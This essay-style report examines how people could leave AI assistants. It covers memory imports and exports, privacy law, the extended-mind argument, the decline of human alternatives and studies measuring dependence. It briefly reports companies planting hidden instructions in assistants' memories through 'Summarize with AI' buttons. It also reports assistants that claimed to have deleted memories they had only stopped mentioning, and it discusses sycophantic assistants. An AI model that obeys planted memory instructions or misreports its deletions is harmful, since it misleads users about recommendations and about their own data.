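Importing is newer. Anthropic advertises its method in *Switch to Claude without starting over*. Claude supplies a prompt, the user pastes it into her old assistant, and the old assistant writes out what it has stored about her. She then pastes that answer into Claude's memory settings. Anthropic promises that this takes under a minute.

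Google launched the same kind of memory import for Gemini in March 2026 and added a way to upload whole chat histories. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives instructions for files from ChatGPT and Claude, up to 5 gigabytes, and says the process may take a day. Users can then search and continue their old conversations in Gemini. The import leaves out project files, as well as images and other files the old assistant generated, according to Thurrott's *Google Makes it Easier to Switch to Gemini*. Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

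| Destination | What the user can bring | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | A description written by the old assistant | The conversations themselves, and whatever the description omits |
| Gemini | A description, and the chat history | Project files, images and generated files |
| Meta's assistant | Chat files | The inferred profile, unless the user copies it separately |

With the copy-and-paste method, the company losing the customer produces the document she leaves with. That company could leave out as much as it liked, and it has a motive to do so. Bogen argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that language models are similar enough for customers to swap one for another, so companies will use what they have stored about people to keep them. *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data* describes one person's move and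 calls the imported summary thin compared with what months or years of conversation had built up. This is a single report, and the prompt could explain the thin summary as easily as the company could.

The imported text is also strange. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) looks at the example in Google's demonstration, a "User Onboarding Memory Log". A program assembled the log from remarks the user had made in passing, and she can add it to Gemini with one click, even if she hasn't read it.

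An import can also carry over instructions that someone else planted. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in February 2026 Microsoft researchers found 31 companies trying to plant instructions in assistants' memories by hiding them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The instructions told the assistant to treat the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. If A had saved one of these instructions, Ana could import it into B without knowing.

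The most important question for Ana is which losses she could recover by waiting. Any competent assistant would learn her preferences within a few weeks of use, such as how formal she is with each client or that she dislikes exclamation marks, but it could never learn how she felt last January. The one-minute import mostly moves preferences, which she could rebuild anyway. For her diary she needs the conversations themselves, with their dates. Gemini would accept them, but Claude's memory import would not.

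Neither kind of import covers her automatic tasks and permissions, which made up more than half of her $120. A good memory import might make her first nights with B feel less strange, but that strangeness was a much smaller part of the total.

### The dossier problem

Tech and Social Cohesion, a newsletter by people who work on technology and conflict, objects that a portable profile is also a dossier on its owner. In a war zone, a phone that holds a readable copy of everything its owner has told an assistant could put the owner in danger at a checkpoint. The new company that receives the copy also has its own rules on training and answers to its own government.

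People in safer places have reason to worry too. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI and proposes a fix*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that courts can compel companies to hand over memory profiles and that breaches can expose them. Ana's history contains two years of symptoms, along with letters about who owes her money. Some of it is confidential to her clients, who never agreed to let her share it with a second company.

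Moving personal context to another assistant also tends to leave the original in place. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* states that downloading activity does not delete it from Google's servers. To remove something from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any file or summary that repeats it. Even then, the information may remain. When Bogen's team tested several assistants in 2025, some reported that they had deleted a memory, but further questioning showed that they had only stopped mentioning it. Providers have rebuilt their memory systems since then, so those results may not hold today. Still, a user who switches assistants should assume that both companies now have her history.

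The objection shows that moving everything is a bad default, but not that people should be unable to move their context. A already has the dossier, so forbidding Ana to copy it would do more to keep her using A than to protect her privacy.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit where Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab, built a tool called Selective Memory to show what a better one might look like. The tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's computer, searches for keywords and patterns that suggest sensitive subjects such as health, money or location, and flags the conversations that contain them. The user then decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and saves a cleaned file for the new service.

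CDT calls the tool a demonstration, and users have to install the programming language Python and go through their conversations one at a time. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that the list of sensitive subjects reflects particular places, and that in Goma or Aleppo a person's ethnicity or presence at a protest may put them at risk. Ana's diary is mostly about her health, so the filter would flag most of it, even though it is what she most wants to take.

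A user can also avoid the problem by letting less context build up. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create memories. Tech and Social Cohesion mentions an assistant for young peacebuilders that keeps nothing after a session ends. Someone who works this way builds up no dossier and has almost nothing to move to another assistant, but she has to explain her situation again each time.

### A common format or a common store

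The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which works with technology companies on moving personal data between services, has published a proposed standard that would make exported conversations look the same wherever they come from. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* describes a structured format for messages, context and metadata (details such as when someone sent a message).

A common format is useful mainly as a list of what an export must include. It may not be essential, since DTI itself observed in *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) that an AI service may be able to accept data in any layout and work out what it means. Gemini already takes files from two competitors. But an importer can only interpret what the exporter included. If A left the dates out of its export, B could not tell last winter's entries from this winter's.

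A more ambitious proposal would store the context outside the assistants. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop that Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) ran with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud division, describes a design called the Human Context Protocol. Ana would control the store that held her context, and assistants would have to request access to it. If B needed context to draft a letter, the store would check what Ana had allowed B to see and send only the few permitted entries relevant to letters. It would also log the request, and Ana could withdraw B's permission at any time. To change assistants, she would grant access to a different one, without having to move any files.

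The design separates what a user has declared from what a program has inferred about her and leaves the inferences open to correction, which would help with the invented migraine.

Earlier schemes for personal data stores attracted few users, partly because people had to host the stores and keep filling them. According to the Stanford report, assistants may make this easier, since people can now add to a store by talking. The report also acknowledges that the companies best placed to build such a layer gain the most from keeping context where it is, and that switching costs will rise if a few of them run it. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) see the same obstacle and suggest a memory "hub" that each user picks, connected through the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard for linking AI applications to outside data. Ana would then depend less on A and more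 on whoever ran her hub.

### What the law requires

If Ana lives in the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to data portability. She can ask a company for the personal data she has "provided" to it, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass that data on to another company. She can also have the first company send it directly to the other where technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means and on the basis of her consent or a contract with her.

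The word "provided" limits this right. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities said in guidance that it covers what a person types in and what a service observes about her use, but not what the company infers from either. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), a blog post, applies this to assistants and concludes that their outputs often fall outside the right as well. On that reading, Ana's dictated diary entries are portable, but the one-page summaries that A wrote for her specialist may not be.

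A company can argue that its inferences about a user are its own work, and that handing them over would help competitors copy its methods. The user can answer that the company made them entirely from things she told it. The study of donated histories gives her some support, at least for the older saved memories. If roughly three quarters of those only restate or paraphrase what users said, it is hard to see why users should lose the right to them because of the rewording. The user's argument is weaker for the background profile, which draws on many conversations at once.

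Ana also has a broader right, under Article 15, to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, including inferences. The 80 participants used this right. It does not require A to send the copy to B, and neither right requires B to do anything with it.

ChatGPT's export includes the assistant's replies, which Article 20 may not cover. The article does cover direct transfer from one service to another, but this mostly doesn't exist, according to DTI's *A turning point for AI portability*, written in early 2026. DTI doubts that technical difficulty is still a plausible excuse.

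The EU's Digital Markets Act could go further. It imposes special duties on the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", and can cover virtual assistants. A gatekeeper must give users free and continuous access to the data they provide and the data their use generates. But these duties apply only to services the European Commission has designated. DTI reports that during the EU's review of the Act, the Open Markets Institute and others called on the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots. Without a designation, the Act gives Ana no claim against A.

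### Could the memory be part of Ana?

Losing accumulated context could be worse than losing property if a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind is right. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he learns. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, the notebook is part of his mind, and he already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may, in some cases, be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

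If A's memory is part of Ana's mind in this sense, closing her account would injure her. But not every notebook counts as part of its owner's mind. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's because he always has it with him, routinely consults it, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts that information without checking. He also wrote the information down because he accepted it at the time, although they were unsure whether this last condition is necessary.

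The illness diary meets these standards fairly well. Ana dictated it herself and believes what it contains, but she consults it only before appointments, and its older entries are hard to find among several hundred conversations. The inferred profile meets them poorly. Ana did not enter its contents and has never seen all of them. They also change without her doing anything, whereas Otto's notebook keeps what he wrote in it. The inferred profile therefore has the weakest claim to be part of her, even though it is the layer that companies advertise as knowing the user.

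A defender of the argument can reply that ordinary memory has the same faults. People do not choose most of what they remember, and their memories change between recollections. This reply makes the last condition look too strict, but it does not help with access. Inga's memories are unreliable, but when she recalls something, she is aware of what she recalls. Ana encounters the profile's contents only through their influence on A's answers, so A could use a detail about her for years without her learning of it.

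The extended-mind argument may not be needed. In *Memory Summary cannot replace Saved Memories for creative work*, a fiction writer objected to the change in ChatGPT's memory because the stored characters, plot threads and rules of an invented world were part of the foundation of the work. Losing them would be serious whether or not they were part of the writer's mind, just as losing the only manuscript of a novel in a fire would be. Similarly, Ana's loss is more than an inconvenience because her specialist may misjudge her treatment without last winter's entries. The extended-mind argument would matter more in deciding what a company owes her for destroying the material, since people usually treat injury as worse than damage to property.

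### Easier to leave for whom?

Suppose every tool described here worked perfectly, and Ana could move all her context to B in a minute. A critic could say that this improves the wrong kind of exit, because it makes it easier for her to switch to a rival assistant but not to a notebook or a friend.

Ana might even come to rely on assistants more. Anthropic promises newcomers that the "first conversation feels like your hundredth". If that is true, she would no longer go through a clumsy few weeks after switching, when she might notice which tasks she can easily do herself. And if she knew that nothing would be lost, she would have less reason to keep her own records. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either. There is also an effect in the other direction, because someone who no longer fears losing her diary is freer to leave A for a notebook as well as for B.

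The critic is right about memory imports, which only another assistant can use, but a person can also read exports. In one of the Stanford report's examples, a boy moves to another state with his family and, through a parent, authorizes his new clinic to see his vaccination record. Portable context helps him use a service provided by people.

The same thing could happen with Ana's diary. Copying out her old entries one conversation at a time would take her six days. Suppose it would take two if she had the whole history in a file on her computer, sorted by date and searchable. The raw download is formatted for programs, so she might need help, perhaps even from B, which could sort the file once. After that, she could keep the diary in a notebook.

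Giving up the assistant's help with her letters, scheduling and diary all at once would have taken nine days, one more than she could bear. With the export it would take five, so she could close her account and manage all three without any assistant, provided she had asked for the export while she still had access.

It does nothing for her nights, because a file of old conversations cannot stand in for someone to talk to.

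## When human alternatives disappear

A human alternative is a person or human-run service that could do what the assistant now does. Ana had one at night until her friend moved away. The assistant didn't cause that loss, but widespread use of assistants can also make human alternatives disappear without anyone choosing that result. People may stop calling a friend or an adviser until the relationship lapses. A human-run service may lose the visits it needs to stay open. A bank may decide that software can answer its phones.

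### An advice service with 2,000 visits

Suppose Ana's town has an advice service that answers questions about benefits, debts and contracts. It costs $60,000 a year to run, nearly all of it rent and salaries, and takes in $40 per visit, so it needs 1,500 visits a year to cover its costs. It gets 2,000, from about 670 clients who each come three times a year. Last year Ana went once about an unpaid invoice, once about her taxes and once about a sickness benefit.

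This year Ana asks her assistant about the invoice and keeps the other two visits. The other clients each move a third of their visits to an assistant too. That leaves 1,333 visits, which bring in about $53,300, and the service closes. When the benefits office later sends Ana a letter turning down her claim, she has nobody to take it to.

Ana had believed that she could always go back, and so had everyone else. Each of them had good grounds for believing it, since Ana's missing visit only took the total from 2,000 to 1,999. With *N* visits a year and *B* needed to break even, the service closes once clients move more than this share of their visits:

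> 1 − *B*/*N* = 1 − 1,500/2,000 = 25 percent

The clients don't know this figure, and knowing it would hardly help them. If the other clients are gradually leaving, Ana can't save the service by making one extra trip.

The service could try charging more. At $45 a visit, 1,333 visits would just cover its costs if the new price drove nobody away. If it lost another tenth of its visits, its revenue would fall back to about $54,000 and it would have to raise the price again, while one more question to an assistant costs Ana almost nothing.

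Reopening a service is also harder than closing it. One client returning can't bring it back, and even if all the old clients want it back, by then the advisers have other jobs and someone else has the lease.

### Free to leave one at a time

The exit test is applied to one person at a time, using whatever alternatives exist at that moment. The day before the service closed, every client would have passed because they could still have left the AI assistant for the service. Each person can therefore pass the test while all of them are losing their exit.

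A related problem arises even if the service survives. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people locked in a room with a key that will let out only one of them. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't try, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen was writing about workers' chances of rising out of their class, but people who rely on assistants can face the same problem. Suppose the advice service had cut its staff but stayed open, with room for 1,500 visits. Any one client could go back to it. But if the assistants failed for good, clients would want 667 more visits, and the service would have room for only 167 of them.

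Requiring that everyone be able to leave at once would make the test too strict. Bus passengers could not all find taxis on the same morning, and nobody thinks this makes it wrong to rely on buses. It seems right to require instead that Ana's alternative be likely to last, given what other people are doing. But applying the test would then partly mean predicting what strangers will do, which Ana is in no position to do. This change also affects who could be blamed. Ana did nothing wrong by asking her assistant about an invoice, so any complaint belongs with those who could have kept the service open.

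Keeping the service open would have taken about $6,700 more a year, or $10 per client, and many clients would probably have paid that just to know it was there. The economist Burton Weisbrod described this problem in 1964, using parks and hospitals as examples. People value being able to use such a place one day, but the operator can charge only those who come, so it may close even when keeping it open would be worth the cost.

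### What people would pay for everyone to leave

Economists usually value a free product by asking how much money a person would want to give it up. The answer depends on whether other people use the product, which the usual question holds fixed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) varied this by asking more than 1,000 US college students, in three steps, about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A random draw set the price on offer, so students gained nothing by misstating what they wanted.

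| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked the other participants on campus to leave for money | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Taken at face value, being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than a campus with no TikTok. They call this a product market trap, meaning that people use a product they wish did not exist because being left out would be worse. When they include students who weren't on TikTok, the average payment for everyone to quit rises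 from $24 to $43.

The students might have just disliked technology companies or seeing people on their phones. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, and users wanted to be paid to give those up even if everyone else did too. A more serious weakness is that only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who refuse to consider leaving may value the platforms more.

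Nobody appears to have run all three steps for AI assistants. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) took the first step by asking US adults how much money they would want to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The average was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 the previous July, but the median was $11.40. Other people would keep their chatbots, so we can't infer from these figures how much users would want if everyone stopped using them.

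*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to the third step. In its main experiment, 993 US parents of teenagers reported how much they would pay for a premium AI subscription for their child. The amount rose by more than 60 percent when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 percent. Yet 44 percent of parents said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. Some parents had also read that students with access to AI did nearly 20 percent worse when later tested without it. Of these parents, 57 percent preferred that no student be allowed to use it, but the warning hardly changed what they would pay.

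This looks like the same kind of trap. But the last question was yes or no, so it didn't measure the monetary value of everyone leaving. The parents also feared their children would fall behind, which is a different concern from losing tutors or teachers.

The method would also need changes before researchers used it on the advice service, because four weeks without assistants would not reopen the service. If they asked Ana after the closure how much money she would want in exchange for the whole town giving up assistants, she would picture a month with neither an assistant nor an adviser, and would ask for a lot. The assistant would look valuable partly because the adviser had gone. Researchers should instead ask before a service closes, or describe a town where it had stayed open.

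### Friends and advisers who fall out of use

The best evidence that ordinary use of assistants crowds out human contact comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either two weeks or one day. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company, but the two-week group still became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had more in-person contact.

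Some participants asked other people questions they would otherwise have put to an AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. An assistant saves the effort of asking someone, but it can also remove a reason to call them. However, only 7.7 percent of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3 percent reported little or no change in social life. The researchers found no effect on mood.

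The result is also reassuring about exit. ChatGPT may have reduced how often these users talked to friends and family, but friends and family were still available when the users turned to them. Loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, as one would expect if contact declines gradually, though long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

A person can also keep her friends but come to want their advice less. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic assistants, which frequently affirm what the user already believes. After three weeks with one, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Someone who finds her sister's honesty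 tiring may stop asking for her advice even though the sister would still give it.

Survey data on young people are less worrying. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion, but around 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, almost four in five companion users would still have a strong friendship in person.

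People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to use it or using it made them lonelier. The researchers also found that online friendships with other people tended to add to in-person friendships instead of replacing them, but this is only weak evidence about the effects of AI companions.

People can also have friends without confiding in them. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey across 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization. More than a third of the young people surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is consistent with young people starting to confide less in other people, but also with their telling the AI things they had never told anyone.

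Some findings contradict the worry. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study in which teenagers who used AI often, but within limits, had the strongest social lives, while those who didn't use it were the most isolated. The non-users were also the poorest group, so poverty may explain their isolation better than the lack of AI does.

All these studies survey only users, but a friendship depends on two people. If Ana stops calling a friend for two years, the friend may find others to rely on and have less time for her later. A survey of Ana would not detect this until she tried to call.

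### Services that lose their users

Question-and-answer forums are the closest real case to the advice service. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions and volunteers answer them in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to it. The decline continued, and by December 2025 programmers were posting fewer than 4,000 questions a month, less than a quarter of the number a year earlier, according to the news site DevClass.

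Nobody had to pay for each question, so the forum has no break-even point like the advice service's. It needs enough volunteers who still check it, and they have less reason to when few people ask questions. The old answers remain online, so a programmer with an old problem can still leave her assistant and look it up. But if her problem concerns software released last month, the forum may have no discussion of it.

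Assistants are probably not the whole explanation, because Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, and many newcomers found it unwelcoming. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no such decline in Reddit's programming communities and suggested that social ties among members protected them. People who visit a forum partly for each other's company may keep coming after they no longer need the answers.

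Ana is a human alternative too. If most of her clients let an assistant translate their routine letters, she may have to take a salaried job, and a client who wants a person to translate one difficult contract will no longer be able to hire her. That client may have been willing to pay her, but one contract wasn't enough work to keep her in business.

### When an institution removes the person

A company can end human support with a single decision, even while many customers still use it. But some have found that they moved too fast. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that Klarna was hiring people again because its chief executive wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a voice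 bot, then reversed them within weeks and admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed.

These are only two cases, and both involve companies whose customers could switch to a competitor. People who need an answer from the tax office do not have that option.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect reversals like Klarna's to become rarer. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them in roles such as worker, customer and taxpayer. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and the pressure to treat them well will weaken even if nobody intends that. Competition is the part of the argument that matters most for human alternatives. A bank manager may want to keep human staff, but if rivals without them can charge less, the bank will lose business until it does the same. A customer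 who refuses to deal with AI pays more and doesn't change the outcome, just as one loyal client could not save the advice service.

The argument depends on AI doing the work well enough and more cheaply, and on neither customers nor laws preventing companies from replacing people with it. Klarna's change of course suggests that customers can still prevent this, at least for now. Kulveit and his colleagues describe a mechanism that could operate across an economy, but they do not measure how many human alternatives have disappeared.

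### Rights to reach a person

Some laws now guarantee a human channel, and others would if legislators passed them.

| Rule | Status | What a person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Human intervention in certain decisions made entirely by software, if they have legal or similarly serious effects |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Applies since June 2026 | A person to explain a financial service bought online, before signing and in justified cases afterwards |
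| Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service | Passed in December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt | A person instead of an automated system, at large companies and providers of basic services |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Transfer from an AI system to a human agent in the United States |

Under such a rule, a company cannot drop its human staff just because most customers have stopped calling them. All its customers share the cost, including those who never speak to anyone, which solves Weisbrod's problem. In practice, the guarantee may still do little for a customer if the person they reach only reads out the same refusal from a screen. European guidance on Article 22 addresses this by calling for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

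These rights would help Ana if a bank's software turned her down for a loan, because a law can make a bank answer its customers. No law could give her a friend who answers at three in the morning. The rights wouldn't help with the advice service either, because nobody has a duty to run one. Its clients would need a council or a charity to provide the missing $6,700 a year.

### People who never had anyone to go back to

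A critic can object that much of this assumes everyone once had somebody to ask, and that an assistant cannot take away an adviser a person never had. Many people use assistants because they cannot afford a therapist, have spent months on a waiting list, or have nobody they trust. In the Gallup study, the characteristic that stood out among young people with none of the kinds of friendship the study covered was having no trusted adult outside the family.

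Relying on an AI assistant may also help people who have no human alternative. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those placed on a waiting list, which is the right comparison for people who would otherwise be waiting for treatment. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average. Therabot was built for treatment and staff monitored its conversations, so a general assistant might do worse.

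The objection refutes the claim that assistants always deprive their users of a human alternative. It does not settle whether people who could never do a task unaided can legitimately rely on an assistant for it.

If the advice service has a waiting list, it can also lose some demand to assistants and stay full. Suppose people wanted 3,000 visits a year and the service had room for 2,000. If 1,000 of those visits went to assistants instead, the service would still be full and the queue would be gone. It would have to close only if it lost more than half of the 3,000. Where demand is far above supply, as it often is for therapy, assistants are unlikely to put human services out of business by taking their clients, and they may shorten the wait for people who want to see a person.

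People on a waiting list for therapy still have a human alternative, though a late one, and the length of the list is often the best argument for hiring more therapists. If many of them settle for an AI assistant and leave the list, a health authority might conclude that it has enough staff, even though some of those who left would still have preferred a therapist. To work out how many therapists to hire, the authority would also have to ask the people who left whether they still want one.

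## Testing in advance whether someone could stop

Ana's case gave the numbers, including how many days it would take her to leave and how many she could bear. Real users don't know these figures about themselves, and losing an assistant is a disruptive way to learn them. Researchers have looked for less disruptive ways, such as reading people's conversations or paying them to stop for a while. Banks face the same problem with their technology suppliers, and regulators make them write a plan for leaving and test it.

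### Reading 1.5 million conversations

The largest body of evidence comes from a study Sharma and colleagues published in January 2026. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between December 12 and 19, 2025. Their main subject was disempowerment, which they say happens when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

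Language models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small one, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7 percent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three covered disempowerment potential, for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely: dependence on the AI, emotional attachment to it, treating it as an authority, and being in a vulnerable state.

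To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74 percent of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96 percent. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the small model wrongly discarded about 12 percent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the published rates are probably a little low.

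Anthropic estimates that severe disempowerment potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs that they had adopted the AI's value judgments or had acted against their own values, often with regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the result suggests a company can't rely on satisfaction scores to find users who are in trouble.

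### The dependency scale

The "reliance and dependency" scale is the part of the study most relevant to the exit test, because it centers on what happens when the AI is unavailable. Sharma and colleagues wrote short examples for each level and told the rating model not to treat long conversations, frequent visits or gratitude as signs of dependence.

| Level | Description | One of the examples | Share of conversations |
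|---|---|---|---|
| None | Functions normally without the AI | Someone who wants a raise asks for help preparing for a performance review | about 99 percent |
| Mild | Uneasy without it, but copes | A medical student feels strange studying alone and worries about the exam, where the AI won't be available | about 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Has difficulty without it and is distressed when it is unavailable | Someone comes back three times in a day about a conflict with a boss, and says nothing else is calming | about 1 in 450 to 500 |
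| Severe | Cannot function without it | Someone asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to go to work | about 1 in 2,500 |

The study found 3,850 conversations at the moderate or severe level. In roughly a quarter of them, the user had no other support, had lost touch with it or refused to use it. In most of the others, the user had some human support, but with gaps that the AI filled.

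Sharma and colleagues treat dependence as an amplifying factor, not as disempowerment itself. Conversations with more dependence also had more disempowerment potential, but someone could be unable to get through the day without Claude and still see her situation accurately and act on her own values. They also don't think losing a skill always disempowers people, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The 1 in 2,500 figure is therefore an estimate of how often severe dependence shows in a conversation, not how often it does harm.

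### What the transcripts leave out

The figure also counts conversations, not people. Suppose 100,000 people each have 25 conversations in a week. At a rate of 1 in 2,500, severe dependence would show up in 1,000 of those conversations. If severely dependent users showed it in every conversation, the 1,000 conversations would come from 40 people, or 1 user in 2,500. If each showed it in only one conversation a week, they would come from 1,000 people, or 1 user in 100.

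Some of the scale's examples require information that a single transcript rarely contains. In one, a user discusses a relationship in 15 to 20 conversations over three months. The rating model processes one conversation at a time, so it could detect this pattern only if the user mentioned it. Anthropic suggests studying users instead of single exchanges. That would help, but someone would have to link everything a person has told the assistant, which would create another dossier on her.

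A second weakness is that the ratings depend on what users say. Sharma and colleagues told the model to go by explicit evidence and not to guess at a user's state of mind. This prevents many false alarms, but it misses people who never mention their reliance. When Ana dictates "headache, left side, since noon", nothing in the conversation shows that she would need six days to copy out her old entries. A programmer who can't write code without Claude might never be rated, because the first step discards purely technical requests. The ratings can also overstate reliance, since "I couldn't live without you" is often just a way of saying thanks.

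The scale also combines how hard it is to stop with whether the person would manage afterward, which the exit test treats separately. One "moderate" example is a user with chronic anxiety who talks to the AI three or four times a week. When it is unavailable, the user texts a partner or does breathing exercises. These alternatives are harder and take longer, but they work. By the definition used for Ana, this person relies on the AI without being dependent on it. Even one of the "severe" examples, a user with depression who panicked during an outage, keeps up basic functioning. Moderate conversations outnumber severe ones by about five to one, so a count of dependent users that combines the two may include many who could leave.

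A smaller problem is at the other end of the scale, where the four examples for "none" include a driver recovering from an accident and a contented introvert. Being without the AI doesn't come up in any of the four, and they would fit the vulnerability scale better.

### Planting mistakes

Another approach is the reliance drill, which Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An organization secretly puts mistakes into an AI system's advice, and users who notice and reject them pass the drill. Companies do something similar when they send their own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks.

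In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients. The hospital first chooses a kind of mistake to plant, which should be small but medically important. It then assesses the risks and sets up the email system so that doctors cannot send the faulty messages. It plants a mistake in about one draft in a thousand. Afterward, the hospital checks for side effects, such as doctors becoming too suspicious of good advice, and warns or retrains those who missed the mistake. Hunter and colleagues rule out drills on live systems for uses like nuclear command, where even a brief deception could be catastrophic.

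They suggested testing the method on about 150 medical students but reported no trial, and nobody appears to have published results from one since. They also acknowledged that a drill measures only a small part of overreliance.

A drill's bigger limitation for the exit test is that it shows whether people check the assistant's work, not whether they could do without it. It would flag Ana if she sent a payment reminder with the wrong amount because she didn't read it, although she could easily have written the reminder herself. It would pass a client who reads no Portuguese but notices the wrong date in a translated contract, although that client couldn't translate any of the contract and so couldn't stop using the assistant.

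### Stopping for a while

The most direct test is to take the assistant away, and the shortest version takes a few minutes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a workplace problem, then took it away and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem as if to their boss. This tests what people took in, but someone could clearly explain an answer that she could never have found alone.

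Longer trials are closer to a real exit. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants so that participants didn't have to rely on willpower. The two groups showed no clear difference in how long they worked each day, though hours worked don't measure how much anyone got done. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, and feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. Data from their accounts showed no clear difference in use, which is a reason to be careful with people's reports of their own habits.

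In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and write at least five diary entries a day. Ten people, mostly students, completed the study.

All ten got through it, but partly by changing what they did. One put work off until the study was over. Another worked overtime or rearranged her schedule because finding material took much longer. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect. Several had felt that asking people for help burdened them, but when they had to ask, two found people more helpful than the AI. Some also understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

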